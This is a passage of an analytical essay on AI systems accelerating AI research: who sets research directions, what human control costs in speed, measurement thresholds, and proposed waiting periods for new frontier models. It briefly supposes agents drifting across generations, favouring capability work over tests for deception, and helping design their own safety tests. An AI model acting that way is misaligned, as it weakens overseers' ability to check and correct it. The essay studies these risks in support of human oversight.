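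METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times the old rate when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is of little use for judging how well agents choose what to study.

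#### What developers say about who decides

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that in its engineering work, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It also reports that in research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

Anthropic has also tested whether its models make good decisions during an investigation. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. The best model in November 2025 beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure had risen to 64%.

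In these cases, the researcher was known to have gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model making every such decision would beat the person more than half the time only if at least about 68% of the person's choices were of the weaker kind. The model may still be useful as an adviser, especially if the researcher asks for help when she suspects she is stuck. The test concerns the next step in an investigation that somebody has already chosen.

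Describing current practice doesn't commit Anthropic to continuing it. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a future in which AI development is largely automated but people still set research directions and judge results. It also describes a further possibility, in which AI systems build their own successors and people move mostly to oversight and verification, but it doesn't say which decisions people would keep in that case.

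In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI says it wants to speed up the work of outside scientists "while keeping them in control". This is an aim for a product, and it doesn't settle who sets the agenda for the agents OpenAI uses in its own research.

#### Why control becomes more expensive

Anthropic puts the share of the work that consists of setting directions in single digits. Suppose it is 5%, that people keep doing it at their old speed, and that agents do everything else s times as fast as people did. The overall speed-up is then

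1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites to explain why speeding up one part of a process often just moves the bottleneck. The table compares the result with that of a company whose agents also set the research directions, and do so equally fast.

| Speed-up of the agents' work | Overall speed-up, people set directions | Overall speed-up, agents do everything | Speed lost by keeping control |
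|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.5 times | 4 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 10 times | 31% |
| 100 times | 17 times | 100 times | 83% |

A company may accept a 13% loss to keep human control. If the loss were 83%, its managers would be under great pressure to give up that control, even if the agents' choices had become no more trustworthy. The calculation counts only speed, so it overstates the loss if people choose better directions than agents do.

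Anthropic also argues that ideas that transform the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents with mediocre research taste could still do most of the useful work, which supports wider delegation. Faster progress could also bring earlier medical treatments and better defences against misuse, and speed up safety research.

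Mediocre taste matters more when the results shape the next decision-maker. A badly chosen study in the flood laboratory wastes hours once, while one in AI research can affect the system that chooses the next hundred studies. Suppose each generation of agents chooses research that leaves its successor with 95% of its own congruence. An α of 0.9 would fall to 0.66 after six generations, though no single step would look alarming. People could correct the drift if they noticed it, and good choices could also accumulate. Anthropic considers both outcomes possible, and is least certain about how alignment would turn out in this future.

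The drift could be hard to notice because capability is often easier to score than safety. An agent that favours measurable problems would make its successor faster and better at coding before it improved the tests for deception. Even if every result were correct, the overseer would end up with a more capable system and weaker means of checking it.

Judging proposals beforehand is difficult too, even for experts. Anthropic reports that work with its models has produced far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, and that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Its researchers understand the subject better than almost anyone, but they are as short of time as the director with 300 proposals a month.

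People outside the company have less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's conclusions without being able to check them.

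#### Who decides when a limit applies

A safety policy that becomes stricter when AI speeds up research needs someone to measure the speed-up. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded that factor. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

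In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. When a measurement is this close to a limit, the result depends on who interprets it, and a company that would have to slow down has a reason to prefer the lower figure. An outside body with access to the evidence should make that judgement.

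#### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would restrict what the newest models may work on. It outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Full recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems building their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

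The speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified government agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

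The waiting period makes the newest model's permitted set change with time. During the wait, the model cannot do capability research, but every other area is open to it, so it could work on safety from the first day. Older models could continue capability research throughout. If a company trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would keep each model from helping to develop its immediate successor.

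The benefit of waiting depends on what people do during the wait. Suppose someone looks for serious faults in the new model every day, has the same chance of finding a given fault each day, and takes 30 days on average to find it. The table also shows the total delay over six generations of models.

| Waiting period | Chance of finding the fault before the wait ends | Total delay over six generations |
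|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 84 days |
| 60 days | 86% | 360 days |
| 90 days | 95% | 540 days |

The 84-day figure comes from *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and he calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei responds to calls for a pause by arguing that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic adds that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was in front, though it expects it would slow down if the others verifiably did too.

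Their disagreement is largely about how likely a catastrophe is and whether rivals would catch up. If Häggström is right about the danger, 14 days is far too short. But the table suggests that even someone less worried should want a longer wait, because faults would often take longer than that to find.

Other critics doubt that such restraint will happen or that calls for it are sincere. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. When the company raised the idea of a slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was no chance of a slowdown anyway.

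Willison (2026) quotes a different objection from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Howard argued that if the company with the best model wanted to slow self-improvement, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Instead, he said, Anthropic was using its best model itself while restricting others, which would increase its power. Howard does not want a slowdown, and his rule would be dangerous if the model could help with cyberattacks. But he is right that any limit a company sets for itself may restrict its rivals more than it restricts the company.

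The permitted set also needs a clearer boundary. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A method that makes safety tests run twice as fast may also make training run twice as fast, so a company could describe the same study as work on either one. An overseer could avoid arguing about a study's purpose by restricting actions she can observe, such as changing the code that trains the next model or using more than a fixed amount of computing.

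Within those limits, she can safely leave some questions to agents. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the training of a small AI system while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. An agent could choose which part of the code to improve, because the checks would catch most mistakes and people could undo the rest. She should herself choose the questions that affect what the next system values, how people monitor it, or what evidence would justify releasing it. She should also control the safety tests, since a successor that helped to design them could share their blind spots.

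The case for changing this verdict would be stronger if outside experts, in a series of blind comparisons, valued the agents' questions about safety as highly as those of the best human researchers, and if independent tests of the resulting systems found no decline in congruence from one generation to the next. Good choices on small tasks would not be enough. The outside experts would also need access to the evidence that Anthropic has so far redacted. Until they have it, slower research is a reason to hire more people who can judge research directions and to give them better tools, which would reduce the delay while keeping the decision with humans.
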